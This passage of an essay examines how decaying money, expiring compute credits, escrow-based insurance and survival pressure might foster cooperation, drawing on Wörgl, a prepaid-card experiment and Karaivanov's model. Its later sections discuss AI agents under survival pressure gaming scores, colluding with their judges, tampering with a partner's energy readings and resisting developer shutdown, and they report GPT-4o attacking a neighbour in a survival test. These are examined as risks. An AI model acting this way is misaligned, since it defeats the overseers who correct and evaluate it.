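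The tax debts may also explain why the notes moved so fast. Anyone who owed tax had an immediate use for them, and someone who passed a note on within days lost almost nothing to the monthly charge. Another critic, Alfred Hornung, thought the notes might have circulated only because of the debts. September expects that residents would have paid off the debts in the second year.

Other currencies suggest that money needn't decay to circulate. September cites Gatch's research on American towns in the 1930s, where local notes did better if residents could pay taxes with them. Those notes earned interest instead of losing value. The WIR, a Swiss currency for businesses, grew out of Gesell's ideas. Its managers had given up his idea of decaying money by 1952, and the WIR still circulates.

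Many people in Wörgl also preferred money that lasted. Some town employees took their wages straight downstairs to the bank to exchange them. The 2% exchange fee was cheaper than the 1% monthly charge on the notes for anyone who planned to keep the money for more than two months. The town had set aside 12,000 schillings to guarantee the notes. By one account, holders exchanged 34,500 schillings' worth in nine months, but the reported fee income implies 66,300. The records of daily exchanges no longer exist, so historians probably can't establish the true amount or what the exchanges cost the town.

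None of these figures measures cooperation. A family that paid its taxes early to get rid of a note helped the town build a bridge, but it would have helped just as much by paying in ordinary schillings. The proceeds of the charge did go to a fund for the poor, but on 8,000 schillings the charge raised only 80 a month.

### Credits with an expiry date

A modern experiment isolates the effect of expiry, which in Wörgl was mixed with everything else happening there. For *Five Facts about MPCs* (2025), Boehm, Fize and Jaravel gave €300 prepaid cards to about a thousand French people and compared their total spending with that of about 90,000 households without a card.

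| Type of card | Share of the €300 that went to extra spending within a month | Extra spending |
|---|---|---|
| No expiry | 23% | €69 |
| Loses about 10% of the remaining balance each week | 35% | €105 |
| Expires after three weeks | 61% | €183 |

Expiry made people spend more, but it shouldn't have affected careful planners. Most households normally spend well over €300 in three weeks, so they could have bought their usual groceries with the card and left the same amount of their own money in the bank. Boehm and colleagues think the deadline may have drawn people's attention away from other considerations.

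An artificial agent that keeps accurate accounts may not react this way. Suppose it uses 100 computing credits a month and has 60 that expire at the end of the month. It can use those first and save its money, so the deadline changes nothing. Expiry matters only if the agent has more expiring credits than it can use. If it has 130, it can spend the extra 30 answering another agent's questions and lose nothing, like the household with more fresh meat than it could eat.

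The agent may still have no reason to help. It could spend the 30 credits on yet another check of its own work, or let them lapse. A hunter's hungry neighbours can see a rotting carcass and will ask for some, but other agents may not know about an agent's spare credits, and they can't take them by force if the provider has tied them to one account. To encourage sharing, a designer would also need to let agents transfer credits and find out who needs them. Even then, if most credits expired, agents would have no savings when a price rise hit them all at once.

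### Paying before anyone knows who will be lucky

Designers could hold some of an agent's savings where the agent can't take them if it leaves, instead of making savings decay. *Dynamic Risk Sharing with Escrow* (Karaivanov, 2026) models an insurer that withholds a fixed amount of each agent's income before anyone knows how lucky the agent will be. The insurer keeps this money in escrow, an account the agent can't empty.

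Suppose the insurer covers many agents, and in each period a coin toss gives each agent either 3 units or 1. Each agent pays 1 unit into escrow in advance, which leaves the lucky half with 2 units and the unlucky half with nothing. The insurer gives each unlucky agent 2 units, so everyone consumes 2. The lucky agents don't have to decide whether to give anything away, because they have already paid.

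In general, let *m* be the average income, *y* the high income and *f* the amount paid in advance. Let *L* be the value of living alone from the next period onwards. Full insurance is possible if

*u*(*m*)/(1 − δ) ≥ *u*(*y* − *f*) + δ*L*.

A larger *f* leaves a lucky agent with less to take away, which reduces the right side. If consuming *c* units is worth ln *c*, the coin-toss example gives these results:

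| Units paid in advance | Lowest discount factor at which everyone can consume 2 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 |
| 1 | Any |

Karaivanov assumes that an agent on its own can't save. But in the last row, an agent wouldn't benefit from leaving even if it could store units without loss. It would leave with 2 units, no more than it would have consumed by staying, and then face an uncertain income that averages 2. Advance payment can therefore cancel the advantage that storage gives a leaver, the subject of the argument's third premise.

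Escrow doesn't stop agents from lying about their luck. Without escrow, a lucky agent that claims to be unlucky receives 1 unit instead of paying 1, so it ends up with 4 units instead of 2. With 1 unit in escrow, it has 2 left and collects another 2, so it still ends up with 4. Karaivanov proves that when agents can hide their income, escrow doesn't improve the best possible contract, even if they can also leave. A program can hold the money and pay it out automatically, but it still needs reliable information about who was unlucky.

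A shared reserve for artificial agents would therefore need advance payments, an account that members can't empty when they leave, and some proof of need. It would have to hold money or promises of future capacity, because nobody can store computing time. Proof of need would be the hardest part, because a provider can record how much computing power an agent used but not whether the agent wasted it or has money in another wallet.

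The reserve would also need a way to recognise its members, or an agent could drain it, leave and return as a new copy. It would work best if members used different providers, so that one price rise didn't affect them all. Someone trustworthy would have to run it, since Karaivanov assumes that the insurer always keeps its promises. Members may also give up more to build a common store than they gain from it, as Ábrahám and Laczó's model shows.

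### Agents that must earn their keep

Other proposals would give agents something like hunger. *AI Systems Have No Hunger*, a post on the Hugging Face forum, proposes a site where agents need coins to keep running. An agent spends coins to answer a user. Other agents read the answers and pay for good ones from their own balances. The site promotes agents whose balance is between 90% and 110% of the desired level and demotes those with less or more. It permanently deletes any agent whose balance reaches zero.

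The case for this is that agents with something at stake would waste less and work more carefully. Reading other agents' answers would make an agent more visible to those who might pay it. The post also suggests that agents that experience scarcity might develop empathy with people who do. The scheme fits the argument about cooperation, since it would create a recurring need and discourage hoarding. A designer could also have people pay the agents, so that helping people became an agent's surest way to survive.

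Agents' need for coins supports reciprocity only if some have coins to spare when others run short. In this scheme, agents use up coins by answering users, while payments between agents only move coins around. Users can buy coins for struggling agents, but if they buy too few, the total shrinks and some agents must fail however well they behave.

The main objection is that survival pressure rewards cheating as well as cooperation. Suppose an agent loses *H* by running out of coins. A gift that prevents this is worth *H* to the agent, but so is a trick that raises its score, a secret deal with the agents that judge it, or a way to stop anyone from deleting it. Increasing *H* makes all of these more attractive. An agent that cares about staying in operation also has a reason to resist developers switching it off to fix a fault.

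A commenter in the same thread makes this objection, warning that agents will optimise "the score, not the spirit of the score". The proposer answers that living things cheat too, and that cheating only has to cost more than honest work. He suggests adding hidden auditors with no coins of their own.

Random audits can deter cheating. If a fake answer earns 10 coins, and auditors check one answer in twenty and fine cheats 300 coins, an agent loses 5 coins on average by cheating. But an agent with two coins left can't pay the fine, and it already faces deletion, the worst that can happen to it. Audits therefore have the least effect on the agents with the most reason to cheat. Pausing such agents instead of deleting them would give them less reason to cheat, but it would also make a partner's help less valuable.

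The experiments so far offer little evidence that giving agents a need to survive makes them cooperate. In the Energy Society, agents that had to spend energy to produce text gave nothing away when their goal was their own energy. In Masumori and Ikegami's test without food, GPT-4o attacked its neighbour in most trials, though other models never did. Neither experiment compared the same agents with and without a need to survive.

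### Having enough and caring about others

A more direct approach is to reward an agent for another's welfare. Yoshida and Man's agents learned to feed a hungry partner only when their own reward depended on the partner's hunger. This gives the agent a different goal rather than restoring the incentives that people get from hunger and spoilage, and it can lead the agent to help a partner that will never repay it.

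Such an agent is vulnerable to the same lie that defeats escrow, in which a partner exaggerates its need. By Aktipis's rule, an agent helps when *k* > 1/*d*, where *k* is its stake in the partner and *d* is the partner's need divided by its own. An agent with a stake of 0.2 won't help a partner whose need is twice its own, but it will if the partner makes that need look ten times the agent's. The agent might also find it easier to alter the reading of its partner's energy than to feed the partner.

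Designers could instead give agents goals they can satisfy, like the earlier target of 100 paperclips with a squared penalty for missing it. If an agent with exactly 100 gives one away, its penalty rises from 0 to 1. If the recipient has 90, its penalty falls from 100 to 81. The recipient gains 19 times what the giver loses, so the threshold for reciprocity, *c*/*b*, is about 5%. If each agent earned a point for every paperclip, the threshold would be 100%.

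An agent that has enough loses little by making a small gift, but that alone gives it no reason to make one. If it has 100 paperclips and no risk of losing any, giving one away still leaves it slightly worse off, and it has no use for a favour in return. It has stopped competing for more, which may be valuable in itself, but it will help only if it might run short later or if the other agent's welfare counts in its own reward. In the second case, a small stake in the other agent's welfare is enough, since *k* only has to exceed 1/19.

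Agents that can be satisfied may also lose out to agents that always want more. If people choose agents by their earnings, they may abandon the moderate ones, much as selfish agents took over the larger groups in Willis and colleagues' simulation.

### Means that need no decay

Contracts, reputation, liability and training can encourage cooperation directly, even if agents never get hungry and their savings last forever. Suppose an agent has a surplus worth 2 if kept and 4 to another agent that needs it now. They have a 30% chance of meeting again, below the 50% that reciprocity requires. The table shows what each measure would have to achieve on its own to make helping worthwhile.

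| Measure | What it would have to achieve |
|---|---|
| Making the surplus decay | The agent would otherwise lose more than 40% of it |
| Making the other agent's need more severe | The gift is worth more than 6.7 instead of 4 |
| Linking rewards, or training the agent to care | The other's gain counts for more than half as much as the agent's own |
| Reputation | The chance that later partners know the agent's record exceeds 50% |
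| A contract with a penalty for refusing | The penalty exceeds 2, or 4 if half of all refusals go unpunished |
| Advance payment | The agent pays the full 2 before it knows who will need help |

Decay and need rely on the chance of a returned favour. The other measures can work between agents that will never meet again.

A contract has to specify when an agent must help, and someone has to check whether it did. Lasting wealth makes contracts easier to enforce, because an agent can hand over a deposit that it will lose if it breaks its promise. Credits that expire at the end of May can't serve as a deposit for a promise to help in June. Designers who make all credits expire to encourage gifts could therefore make it harder for agents to trust each other's contracts.

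Liability also depends on lasting wealth. If the law makes a company pay for harm that its agents cause, the company has a reason to choose careful agents, but only if it has enough money to pay. However, liability mostly discourages harm, and an agent that lets 30 spare credits lapse instead of helping a stranger has probably broken no law.

Reputation can encourage that kind of help if other agents can see an agent's record and the record stays with that agent. An agent that can discard a bad record by opening a new account loses little by refusing to help.

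Training can lead an agent to help another even when nobody is watching and the other agent can never repay the favour. Claude 3.5 Haiku's gifts in the test without food may be an example. But learned behaviour can be fragile, since GPT-4o attacked much less often in that test when the researchers described it as a player in a game.
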